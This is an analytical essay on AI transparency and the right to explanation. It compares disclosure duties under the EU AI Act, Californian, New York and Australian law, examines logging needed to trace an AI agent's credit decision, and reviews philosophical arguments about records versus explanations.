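The AI Office and national authorities can request a model's technical documentation. It covers the architecture and number of parameters, the training method and the reasons for key design choices, test results, the origin and selection of the data, and the computing power and energy used. Companies that build on the model receive a description of its capabilities and limitations, instructions for integrating it, and some information on the data. The public gets only a summary of the content used for training.

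Developers of free, open-source models must publish the summary, but they do not have to prepare the first two documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026.

The credit formula performs one task, so Article 53 does not apply to it. Anyone can read a summary of what a popular chatbot was trained on, but the applicant cannot find out which past loans were used to build the formula used to decide her case. This difference makes more sense given that the summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest enforce their rights.

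### What the training summary reveals and omits

Developers fill in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. It asks for these main kinds of information:

- **Size:** a broad range for each type of content. The middle range for text runs from one billion to ten trillion tokens.
- **Public datasets:** the names of large ones, meaning those that make up more than 3% of the public data for a type of content.
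- **Licensed and other private data:** whether the developer has licences from rights holders, and for which types of content.
- **Scraped websites:** the crawlers used, the collection period and the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **User data and synthetic data:** whether the developer trained on its users' data or on the output of other AI models.
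- **Processing:** measures to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content.

If a large developer scraped a million domains, it would list 100,000 of them. A national newspaper would probably find its domain on the list but would not learn which articles the developer had taken. The owner of a small blog would probably not find its domain there, and could not conclude from its absence that the developer had not scraped the blog.

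The size ranges are also so wide that one model in the middle range could have been trained on 10,000 times as much text as another. The template does not cover how heavily the developer weighted each source or who labelled the data, so nobody could use a summary to trace a particular output to a particular source.

There are two reasons to keep it short. A full list of sources would give competitors valuable information about how the model was made, and a list of every web page would be too long for most people to use. A search tool that let people look up their own domain would solve the second problem without publishing the list, but the template doesn't require one.

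Since January 2026, a similar California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data include copyrighted works or personal information.

### Safety disclosures in California and New York

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, regulates how developers of frontier models manage catastrophic risk. It defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and decide whether to release a model. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments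 and the role of any outside evaluators.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. It does not cover wrongly refused loans, however many there are.

Developers write their own frameworks, so a vague one is easier to comply with than a precise one. They may redact trade secrets and details whose publication would endanger security, but must describe and justify what they removed as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later compare it with what the company published.

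The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to state officials rather than the public. The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

### Automated decisions in Australian privacy policies

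From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies if a computer program uses personal information to make a decision, or does something substantially and directly related to making it, and the decision could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The country's privacy regulator, the OAIC, published guidance in September and introduces it in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

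The policy must list the kinds of personal information the programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds they help people make. An Australian bank using the invented formula would have to disclose that a program decides on loans using income, payment history and time at an address. It could leave out the weights and the cut-off of 50, and it would not have to tell the applicant anything about her own case.

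The Australian rule covers any computer program, so no one has to decide whether a short weighted sum is an AI system. Its weakness is that the disclosure goes in the privacy policy, which few people read before they apply for a loan. Those who do read it may learn little from a general list of decisions.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, a term that largely overlaps with general-purpose models, on 100 indicators worth one point each. Of these, 34 cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use. Two team members independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The team settled the rest by discussion and then let the companies respond, which raised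 scores by almost ten points on average.

The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages. They met 15% of those indicators on average, and eight companies met none. They met 69% of the indicators on acceptable use. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. Google was not one of the four, and it is large enough that SB 53 requires it to publish a summary with its new frontier models.

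IBM's score is the best evidence that developers can disclose far more than they do. It is weaker evidence about the largest developers, because IBM sells mainly to businesses and, according to the index, companies that do so are generally more open.

The average fell 17 points from 58 in 2024, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the team raised its standards and kept only nine indicators unchanged. Only seven companies wrote their own reports in 2025, so the team gathered the information on the other six, with some help from an AI agent. Some companies did stop disclosing information, however. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

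The index also gives every indicator equal weight. A company gets the same credit for publishing a change log, which all 13 did, as for naming its sources of licensed data, which only IBM did. The EU template would not fix the lack of disclosure about licensed data, because developers can complete it without naming their licensors.

The 2025 scores also cannot show whether Article 53 works, because the team assessed models that were the companies' flagships in May 2025, before the article applied. Those models do not need a training summary until August 2027.

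Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) examines how 13 organisations document their models' impacts after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the researchers reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and considered practices such as sharing usage information and reporting incidents. Partnership on AI found uneven progress and warned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. Much of the disclosure under Article 53 is private, as are the incident reports in California and New York.

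### Who learns what

| Duty | Audience | That AI is used | What it was made from | How its risks are managed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, article 50(1) and (3): notices | People who interact with a system or are exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, article 50(2): marks | Anyone with a suitable detector | Yes | No | No |
| AI Act, article 50(4): labels | Viewers and readers | Yes | No | No |
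| AI Act, article 53: technical documentation | AI Office and national authorities, on request | No | Yes | Partly, through test results |
| AI Act, article 53: information for companies building on a model | Those companies | No | In outline | Partly, through known limitations |
| AI Act, article 53: training summary | Public | No | In outline | Only the removal of illegal content |
| California, AB 2013 | Public | No | In outline | No |
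| California, SB 53, and New York, RAISE Act | Public; state officials for incidents | No | No | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| Australia, Privacy Act | Readers of a privacy policy | Yes, for any computer program | No, only the kinds of personal information used | No |

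## Whether a past decision can be reconstructed from the required records

Explaining a past refusal depends on records kept at the time. Mahale finds a sixteen-month gap in the AI Act's timetable. Affected persons have had a right to an explanation under Article 86 since 2 August 2026, but companies' duty to keep the logs and documentation that could support one begins only on 2 December 2027, as does the authorities' power to demand the logs.

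### When the right to an explanation begins

The wording of Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates, supports Mahale's reading. The general date is 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which contain the duties on documentation and logs, but they did not list Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. They listed the postponed parts precisely and could easily have included Article 86.

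A bank could argue that Article 86 does not yet apply to credit scoring, because no credit-scoring system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The article covers decisions based on the output of a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. Article 6(2) makes the systems in Annex III high-risk. It belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III, which the outline of the Act in the European Commission's *Article 86* lists as the section on classification, and that section is among those postponed.

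Lawmakers exempted one paragraph of Article 6 from the delay, Article 6(5), which concerns the Commission's guidelines for classifying systems. If they had wanted Article 86 to work from August 2026, they could have exempted Article 6(2) as well. Mahale's side can answer that "high-risk" is only a label here, since Annex III already lists the systems Article 86 refers to. Courts are also reluctant to interpret a right as being in force but covering nobody.

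The Austrian legal opinion *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025) predates the postponement and gives August 2026 as the expected start date for most of the Act's remaining provisions, unless the planned amendments changed it. It discusses a related question about Article 6(3), which takes some Annex III systems out of the high-risk category, for instance because they do not materially influence decisions. Most commentators think that Article 86 does not cover those systems because it applies only to high-risk systems, and Wendehorst and Dorffner largely agree. If Article 86 takes its exceptions from Article 6, it may take its starting date from there too. The analogy is imperfect because a system exempted by Article 6(3) stays outside the high-risk category, whereas a credit-scoring system will fall within it once the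 postponed rules apply.

Wendehorst and Dorffner also agree with critics who would have placed Article 86 near Article 26, which contains the deployer's other duties. Lawmakers would then have postponed it along with the rest of Section 3. Article 26 requires deployers, among other things, to tell people that a high-risk system is being used on them. On Mahale's reading, the bank must therefore already explain the system's role, even though the AI Act does not yet require it to tell people that it uses the system. That would be an odd result, though a court might still think the article's position in the Act settles the matter.

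Summaries of the amendments differ on how much is postponed. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) says the Act becomes generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* ties the delay to the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Both are consistent with Mahale's view. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes the whole legal framework for high-risk systems as postponed, and the law firm SZA similarly writes that the rules on high-risk systems will apply later. FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026) does not list Article 86 among the duties already in force, although its list includes "general AI Act provisions".

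These summaries are not strong evidence because they are general guides for companies and do not discuss the conflict between Article 86 and Article 6(2). A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the right to an explanation, but it predates the postponement. The question remains open until a court decides it.

### Systems already on the market

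The grace period for existing systems in Article 111(2) could limit the right even more. "This Regulation" applies to "operators" of such systems only after a significant change in design, and the Act counts deployers, such as the bank, as operators.

Read literally, this removes Article 86 along with everything else. Every system a bank uses today was in use before December 2027, so no bank would yet owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, and a bank that kept using the same formula might never owe one.

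The rest of the sentence gives the literal reading some support because it expressly leaves the Act's prohibitions in Article 5 untouched. Lawmakers would hardly have needed to add this if "this Regulation" meant only the technical duties for high-risk systems. But the recital describes the grace period in terms of products, covering when copies may go on sale and when the provider must comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* likewise treats the date a system reached the market as decisive.

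BDS Bayern's guide for Bavarian companies, *Die KI-Verordnung nach dem KI-Omnibus* (2026), applies the grace period to both providers and deployers. It says they need not adapt an older system to the high-risk duties merely because the deadline has passed. A court could accept this description and still apply Article 86, because explaining a decision to a customer does not require adapting the system. That narrower reading of the grace period fits its purpose better than the literal reading does, though it is less faithful to the wording.

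The applicant in the credit example loses little from the uncertainty, because the GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive already entitle her to an explanation. The mismatch between explanations and records exists whichever reading is correct, because she can demand an explanation now but the AI Act's rules on logs do not yet apply.

But Mahale goes too far in writing that nobody currently has a duty to keep a record from which an explanation could be constructed. Mahale acknowledges not having analysed how Article 86 interacts with the GDPR. The CJEU requires a controller to explain the procedure it actually applied to a person's data, which a bank could not do if it had kept no record of that procedure. The GDPR also requires controllers to be able to show that they comply with its principles, and banks have record-keeping duties under financial law. However, none of these rules lists what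 a bank must record about an AI system.

### Who has to explain and who has the evidence

Even complete records may be held by someone other than the organisation that must explain the decision. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that this organisation often lacks the evidence it needs.

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with an AI agent that a software company built on a language model from a large AI developer. The agent reads the application, looks up the applicant's payments, writes an assessment and recommends a decision to a loan officer.

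| Evidence | Usual holder | How the bank can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Application, cut-off, loan officer's part in the decision | Bank | From its own files |
| Agent's standing instructions, tools and version history | Software company | Partly from the instructions for use, otherwise by contract |
| Version of the language model and changes to it | AI developer | Through the software company, if its agreement with the developer covers this |
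| Source of the payment data | Bank or credit agency | From its own files or by contract with the agency |

The bank's own log may not contain the missing information. According to Piernot, companies that connect an AI service to their systems often log its inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt, the documents the service retrieved, the thresholds or any later processing.

Article 86 requires less than this, which makes the bank's problem smaller. Mahale points out that the article requires an explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements, not of how the system produced its output. The bank could write from its own files that the agent recommended a refusal because of two missed payments and that the loan officer agreed. If the agent had wrongly counted a disputed bill, the bank would repeat the error in good faith, and the applicant would have to notice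 it herself.

The provider can also influence whether the bank owes an explanation. Wendehorst and Dorffner think Article 86 does not apply if a system already falls outside the high-risk category at the provider's level under Article 6(3). But they think the deployer of a high-risk system cannot escape the duty by claiming that it used the system only for a minor task, because deployers could then avoid explanations whenever they liked.

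The AI Act treats a pipeline of several services as one AI system with one provider and one deployer. Each has to keep only the logs under its own control, and the Act does not require anyone to combine the logs from the different services. Article 25 can make another company the provider, for instance if it puts its own name on the system. This changes who is responsible, but as Mahale notes, it does not produce evidence of which component caused an output.

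Better information from the provider would help. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* proposes cards that could help meet the transparency duty in Article 13 and also be useful for explanations under Article 86. These cards might help the bank interpret an explanation of the model, but they would not show what happened in one applicant's case.

### Investigating a serious incident

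The AI Act does require providers to look for causes in one situation, after a serious incident. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. After reporting the incident, the provider must carry out the necessary investigations under Article 73(6), including a risk assessment and corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

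One wrongly refused loan would probably not count as a serious incident. But suppose release 7 of the program that counts missed payments had mostly harmed one ethnic group, whose members disputed bills more often, and that this broke anti-discrimination law. The software company's engineers might want to change parts of the live program one at a time until the count was correct. They would have to inform the authorities first, because the changes might make it impossible to tell what release 7 had done. Experimenting on a copy would avoid this problem.

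The rule protects the system but does not specify any records. A bank that deletes old logs on schedule probably does not "alter the AI system", yet those logs might be the only evidence of whom the program had harmed. The provider also needs to learn of the incident, but lawmakers postponed the Article 26 duty that requires deployers to report serious incidents to it.

Mahale reads Article 73(6) as in force since 2 August 2026 because, like Article 86, it is in Chapter IX. Article 73(6) also concerns high-risk systems, so the same doubt about Article 6(2) applies. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the European Commission consulted on draft guidance for serious incidents in September 2025 but still had not published the final version when the Forum wrote its summary in summer 2026.

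### Which of an agent's steps mattered

An investigator who has every record of an agent's run may still not know which step caused the outcome. Mahale shows this with a chain of four steps whose outcome is the average of the values from the lookup and the final action. The final action copies the lookup's value if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.9, and otherwise reverses it. In the credit case, a 1 from the lookup could mean a missed payment, and a 1 from the final action could mean a recommendation to refuse credit. Both steps produced 1 in Mahale's example, so the outcome was 1.

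A step's effect is the average outcome over many reruns from that step, minus the actual outcome. When the later steps use fresh random numbers, the opening step and the lookup both have a measured effect of 0.5 − 1 = −0.50, although the opening step does not influence the outcome.

The filler step causes a similar confusion. The lookup comes before it and stays at 1, while the final action runs again and produces 1 90% of the time. The average outcome is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the filler step appears to have an effect of −0.05, the same as the final action.

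| Step | Influences the outcome? | Effect with fresh random numbers | Effect with the original random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening step | No | −0.50 | 0 |
| Lookup | Yes | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Filler step | No | −0.05 | 0 |
| Final action | Yes | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Reusing the original random numbers, as in the last column, separates the steps that mattered in this run from those that did not.

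More reruns would not help an investigator who used fresh numbers. Mahale proves that in every possible run of this chain, the opening step has the same effect as the lookup, and the filler step has the same effect as the final action.

### When the decisive step shows no effect

Even with the original random numbers, the lookup appears to have no effect whenever the final action reverses it. For example, if the lookup produced 1 and the final action was 0, giving an outcome of 0.5, the lookup's direct influence on the outcome exactly cancels its influence through the final action.

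In such a run, fresh random numbers also give the lookup an effect of zero, while the same calculation gives the irrelevant filler step an effect of 0.95 − 0.5 = +0.45. An investigator who relied on these figures would wrongly blame the filler step.

The investigator can uncover the cancellation by redoing the lookup while holding the final action at its original value of 0. The average outcome is then 0.25, so the lookup has a direct effect of −0.25. A weakness of this measurement is that it often pairs a lookup with a final action that the agent would rarely have chosen.

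The random number should reach 0.9 or more in one run out of ten, and it did in 9.74% of Mahale's 20,000 simulated runs. The cancellation is exact only because the lookup and the final action have equal weights. Mahale chose equal weights as the worst case, so the one-in-ten figure applies to this chain, not to agents in general.

Steps that always give the same result for the same input are a more common source of misleading zeros. When the bank's software compares a score of 44 with the cut-off of 50, it gets the same answer every time, so redoing the comparison shows no effect even though the cut-off decided the case. Mahale recommends reporting how often a step's result changed when the investigator redid it. If it never changed, the zero doesn't measure the step's influence.

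Investigators may also disagree about what counts as the cause. The researcher Jaineet Shah has proposed choosing the last step that still has a measurable effect. Mahale applied this rule to 60 runs of the chain, and it picked the final action every time. A second rule, which chooses the step with the largest effect under the original random numbers, picked the lookup in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible, because Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable, while the second finds the step whose own result made the difference. If an agent wrongly reported a missed payment and then recommended a refusal, the applicant would presumably care more about the false report. A company that names a cause should state which method it used.

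### What the log would have to contain

From these results, Mahale derives a list of what a provider would have to record before anyone could test the causes of an agent's decision. The main technical items are these:

| What to record | Why the investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| The order and type of the steps, and which earlier output each one used | To know what to hold fixed |
| Each step's inputs and outputs | To have an original to compare with |
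| The rule that turns the results into a decision | To measure the same outcome each time |
| A key that recreates each random number | To rerun later steps with their original randomness |
| The probabilities from which a model chose its words | To keep a rerun as close as possible to the original |
| Versions of the model, software and chips | To tell a real effect from a technical difference |
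| What each tool does outside the system | To avoid sending a second letter or payment |
| Outside data as the agent read them, and when | To avoid using today's payment file for last year's decision |

According to Mahale, most existing monitoring tools already record enough to put the steps in order. Testing causes also requires each random number to depend only on the run, the step and the repetition number. If a program takes the next number from a list whenever it needs one, an extra step in the rerun changes the number each later step receives. The provider can build in the required method at no extra cost when it designs the system, but nobody can add it afterwards.

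Rerunning a language model with the same random number can produce a different word. Suppose a model chooses between "approve", "review" and "refuse" with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. A random number up to 0.3 selects "approve", one between 0.3 and 0.7 selects "review", and a higher one selects "refuse". If an earlier change in the rerun shifts the probabilities to 10%, 40% and 50%, the boundaries move to 0.1 and 0.5. The number 0.6 then selects "refuse" instead of "review", even though the probability of "review" is still 40%.

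The two runs would agree 60% of the time. With the original probabilities on record, a better method could raise this to 80%, the highest rate possible for these figures. The difference can be much larger for real vocabularies. In Mahale's simulations with 100,000 words, the runs agreed in as few as 0.44% of cases when the number was reused, compared with 82% for the better method. Storing the probabilities is the most expensive item on the list.

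Even a model set to avoid randomness may give different answers to the same prompt. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, who sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The answers differed because the server's calculations varied with the number of requests it was handling at once. With software that prevents this, all 1,000 answers were the same. An investigator should therefore first rerun a decision with no changes to see how much the result varies.

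Two further items on Mahale's list concern the law more than engineering. The provider should keep an agent's logs for ten years, like the technical documentation, rather than six months. If several companies run parts of the agent, they should also label their entries with a common identifier and state who holds which part, which a provider cannot achieve alone. Keeping all these logs for ten years would also conflict with the GDPR's limits on storing personal data, a conflict Mahale mentions but does not resolve.

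EU law does not require a log of this kind. The 2026 amendments added "Agentic AI" to the Act, but in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring products after sale, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. Mahale suggests using this guidance to introduce some of these records.

Many disputes could be settled with much less than the full list. If an agent had counted the applicant's disputed phone bill as a missed payment, a record of the bills and their status on the day of the decision would reveal the mistake without a rerun. The full list matters when every input is correct and the agent still reaches a strange decision.

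It is unknown how often the records companies keep point to the steps that determined a decision. Mahale planned to test this on a live system by comparing each step's causal effect with simple signals from monitoring tools, such as how long the step took or how much text it produced. Mahale had no access to a suitable system during the study and published the plan without running the test. No provider has tried out the proposed log either.

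## Whether records can replace explanations, or explanations records

Logs that let someone test what caused an agent's decision are expensive to build and keep, and reliable explanations of large models are expensive too. A company with a limited budget might hope to provide only one. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about which matters more, but few claim that either makes the other unnecessary.

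### The reasons for trusting a system

Three years before he published his account of traceability, Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argued that policy should focus on how organisations design and test their systems. His argument has three main premises:

1. People build every computer system for a purpose, and somebody decides that it is fit to use.
2. That person has reasons, which the organisation can record along with its assumptions and the alternatives it rejected.
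3. An explanation of one output tends to describe the mechanism and leave out this context.

He concludes that organisations should disclose the choices, assumptions and tests behind a system, and that policymakers should not seek an explanation of everything it does.

In one of his examples, a credit model learns that well-dressed people tend to earn more. An applicant would learn from a faithful explanation that her clothes had counted against her. A reviewer who examined the design would ask whether good clothes make anyone creditworthy, and could reject the model before a bank used it.

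Kroll also distrusts explanations because a system can attach a plausible one to a wrong answer, and people are inclined to believe machines. An explanation of one person's result also cannot show how a system treats groups. He cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica found that COMPAS had wrongly rated Black people as high-risk nearly twice as often as white people, which no defendant could have discovered from an explanation of their own score.

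The first premise is hard to dispute, but the conclusion does not fully follow. Deciding whether a system is fit to use means judging it as a whole. A bank may have excellent reasons to use a model that judges 95 out of 100 applicants correctly, but the other five will still want to know what happened to them. Even if the software company had documented its credit formula perfectly, the woman in the credit example would still have lost her loan because of a disputed phone bill.

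Kroll accepts part of this. He says that records of the design and explanations of outputs can support each other, and he mentions the rights in American credit law and the GDPR as ways to review individual decisions. He also admits that people who need design information for a review generally cannot get it. He would call it malpractice for a company to train a model carelessly and record no reasons. Calling it malpractice may help a court assign blame, but the applicant would still have no explanation of the decision.

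### Why the rules are what they are

Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, defend records for a different reason. They distinguish inscrutable models, whose rules nobody can follow, from nonintuitive models, whose rules people can follow without seeing why they should hold. Explanation methods mostly address inscrutability, but the law often requires an answer to why a rule should hold, for instance when a court must decide whether a lender had a good reason for a rule that harms one ethnic group.

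A person who reads an explanation usually judges the rule it describes by intuition. It seems sensible, for example, that missed payments should count against a borrower. But lenders value machine learning largely because it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition doesn't help in judging those. The reader then has to find out how the developers arrived at the rule, which requires a record.

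Selbst and Barocas imagine applicants suing a lender whose credit model uses social media data and refuses Black applicants more often than white ones. An engineer who knows only the model's rules could testify only that the social media data predict default. A development record might show that her team had tested the model with and without those data and found a smaller racial gap with them. It might instead show that more obvious data would have worked equally well but cost too much, a case Selbst and Barocas consider harder to judge.

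As a mild example, the credit formula adds two points for each year at the current address. An applicant can learn this from an explanation of the formula, but not why staying at one address should make anyone a better borrower. Perhaps the company wanted to use rent payments but found them too expensive to obtain, so it used years at an address instead. Someone who knew this could argue that the substitute is unfair to people who move for work.

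The record also has to cover what the lender wanted and what it does with the output. A lender that wants few defaults and a lender that wants the highest profit will train their models to predict different things. A predatory lender could use an accurate prediction of default to find reliable borrowers with few alternatives and overcharge them, and an explanation of the model would reveal nothing wrong.

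This is a good argument for keeping records, but Selbst and Barocas call documentation a necessary complement to an account of the model's internals. They accept that some models will remain hard to judge even with both. Their courtroom example works because the judge is asking about the lender's policy, but a borrower who wants to know what counted against her learns little from being told that the team tested two versions.

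### Accurate tools that nobody can explain

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended using opaque AI in medicine, where he thinks tests often deserve more trust than theories. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. But persuasive explanations have done harm. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible because they believed this would keep cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed the theory was false.

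If this is right, a hospital that rejects the more accurate of two diagnostic tools because nobody can explain it will miss illnesses it could have caught. London would allow opaque tools under strict conditions. He would have developers test each tool for a specific task, on varied data and against current practice, and have hospitals use it only for that task. In effect, he is asking for good records of testing.

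London's discussion of a pneumonia model shows both the strength and the weakness of this position. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as safer than others because doctors had sent the asthma patients in its training data straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the network to decide whom to send home would have put such patients in danger. London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who receive the usual care, so the mistake would be using it for another purpose, which a strict limit on its use would prevent.

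But the researchers noticed the danger because a readable model trained on the same data contained a rule about asthma. A reviewer could have discovered the same danger from a record of how the hospitals had treated their patients, but only if the reviewer had thought to ask about asthma.

The argument is weaker for credit than for medicine. Doctors and patients both want the right diagnosis, whereas a bank can profit from a model that refuses some good borrowers, as long as it also refuses enough bad ones. A bank also has trouble finding out when a refusal was wrong. A missed tumour usually becomes apparent eventually, but a bank cannot see whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan. To measure these mistakes directly, it would have to lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects, and few banks would want to pay for that.

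Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, objects to a general requirement that AI systems explain their decisions. He argues that the need for a reason depends on the decision and the harm it could do, whether a person or a machine makes it. A loan refusal calls for a reason, but sorting holiday photographs does not. This seems right, and the loan applicant still has a claim to an explanation.

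His second argument is more troubling for her. He argues that an explanation is useful only to someone who already knows which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and that anyone who knows this could write them into ordinary software and would not need machine learning. The philosopher Buijsman presents this as a Catch-22.

Robbins's argument does not apply to the credit formula, because the bank can know that missed payments are an acceptable consideration and ethnicity is not, without knowing whether a missed payment should lower a score by five points or ten. It needs data on past loans to set that number, and an explanation then lets people check that nothing unacceptable influenced the result. The argument is stronger for nonintuitive patterns, because nobody can say in advance whether they are acceptable. In *Accuracy is not all you need!*, Buijsman (2026) has since argued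 for requiring explainability.

### A person's interest in knowing the rules

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, starts from the needs of the person affected. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a weighty interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. They need to be able to put their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to adjust their behaviour to the rules.
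2. Opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest, particularly in hierarchical institutions that people have not freely chosen to deal with.
3. To protect it, people need a causal explanation of how the rules led to the decision and a normative explanation of why the institution has those rules.
4. The cost of providing both is tolerable.

She concludes that people have a right to these explanations. In the credit example, the causal explanation would give the three inputs, their weights and the cut-off of 50, so the applicant could plan her next application. The normative explanation would give the bank's reason for considering how long she has lived at her address, so she could object that her job requires her to move. London's test results would not let her do either, even if they showed the formula was highly accurate.

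Under the third premise, explanation depends on records, because the formula doesn't show why the address was included. If the company never wrote down its reasons, the bank could only guess at them, and the applicant would have to dispute that guess instead of the company's actual reasons.

A bank might dispute the second premise because nobody has to borrow from it. That reply is weak if most lenders rely on similar scores and the applicant needs a loan to buy a car for work. Most of the criticism concerns feasibility. Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the explanations people have moral reasons to want are difficult, if not impossible, to extract from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly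 targeted.

Requiring explanations may also make decisions less accurate. To defend herself, a person needs a true explanation that she can check. A decision-maker can easily provide one if it can state its criteria in advance, but this is much harder if it has to work them out as it goes, as a committee choosing a research director might. Consumer credit is closer to the easy case because lenders consider a fairly small set of facts about many similar loans. Vredenburgh's fourth premise is therefore more plausible there than it would be for every decision that affects someone's life.

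Studying outcomes, as Taylor proposes, would reveal some wrongs that an explanation would not, such as the racial gap in COMPAS's errors. But it would do little for an applicant whose group fares well on average and whose own file contains a mistake.

Another possible answer to the problem of feasibility is to accept approximate explanations. According to *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, even an explanation that only approximates a black-box model can improve users' working understanding of it, make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate, and help clinicians justify their decisions. These benefits go to professionals who can overrule the tool. A loan officer might benefit in the same way, but an applicant whose only information is a letter needs an explanation that is true of her own case.

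### Justification as a third standard

Górski thinks the debate has focused too much on how a decision was reached and too little on how it can be justified. He borrows this distinction from the philosophy of science, which separates the context of discovery from the context of justification. A judge has to set out the facts, the applicable law and the reasoning that connects them, but not which neurons fired or what mood she was in. If she relied on an expert, she cannot simply write that the expert decided the case. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a credit score should likewise have to give reasons for its decision, not just cite the score.

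He argues that methods such as SHAP and LIME belong to the context of discovery, where engineers use them to find faults in a model. A bank that copies their output into a letter to a borrower complies with the law only in form, he says, and he calls this a "regulatory fiction". A proper answer, in his view, would include the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that the borrower could challenge. He reports that Berlin's data protection authority was the first to require a justification of this kind for automated decisions.

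Such a letter could be a great improvement for the applicant. It might state that the bank does not lend to people with her income who have missed two payments, cite the policy, and name the two bills. She would recognise the phone bill at once.

However, the comparison with judges is weak because an appeal court can overturn a judgment whose stated reasons fail, so what the judge privately thought matters less. A bank usually has no general duty to lend, so if the applicant refuted the reasons in its letter, it could often find others, unless the law made the refusal depend on the reasons it had given. Górski's standard therefore needs a right to a fresh decision. The Consumer Credit Directive provides part of this by letting the applicant ask for a review.

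A justification can also seem legitimate but be unrelated to the real cause of a decision. Suppose a neural network rejected the applicant mainly because of her neighbourhood, which served as a proxy for ethnicity. The bank could still write a convincing letter about her missed payments, and only tests on the model itself would reveal that they weren't the main reason.

Górski notes that American courts accepted the secrecy of the COMPAS risk-assessment program where the decision had a separate rationale. In the leading case, *Loomis*, the defendant therefore received reasons for his sentence without learning how the program had calculated his risk. If the score had influenced the judge, those reasons would not necessarily have shown it.

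Górski suggests that a language model could draft justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods. He recognises that such models can invent facts, and is working on a layer of logical rules to support them. The rules might keep the letter consistent with the bank's policy, but someone would still have to check that the reasons in the letter were the ones that decided the case.

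### Two tests of substitution

The credit refusal is a fair test of whether an explanation can replace a record, because its explanation is as good as one can be. The calculation 20 + 38 − 20 + 6 = 44 is complete, faithful to the model and simple enough to check by hand, but it does not show that the count of missed payments includes a disputed bill.

The counterfactual with one fewer missed payment comes closer. It tells the applicant where a mistake would matter, but not that there was one.

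Someone who favours explanations could answer that the bank should explain the whole system, including the program that counts bills. The letter would then state which two bills the program had counted and that it ignores disputes, which would expose the error. But to write that letter, the bank would have to use the event log to look up the bills and their status on the day of the decision.

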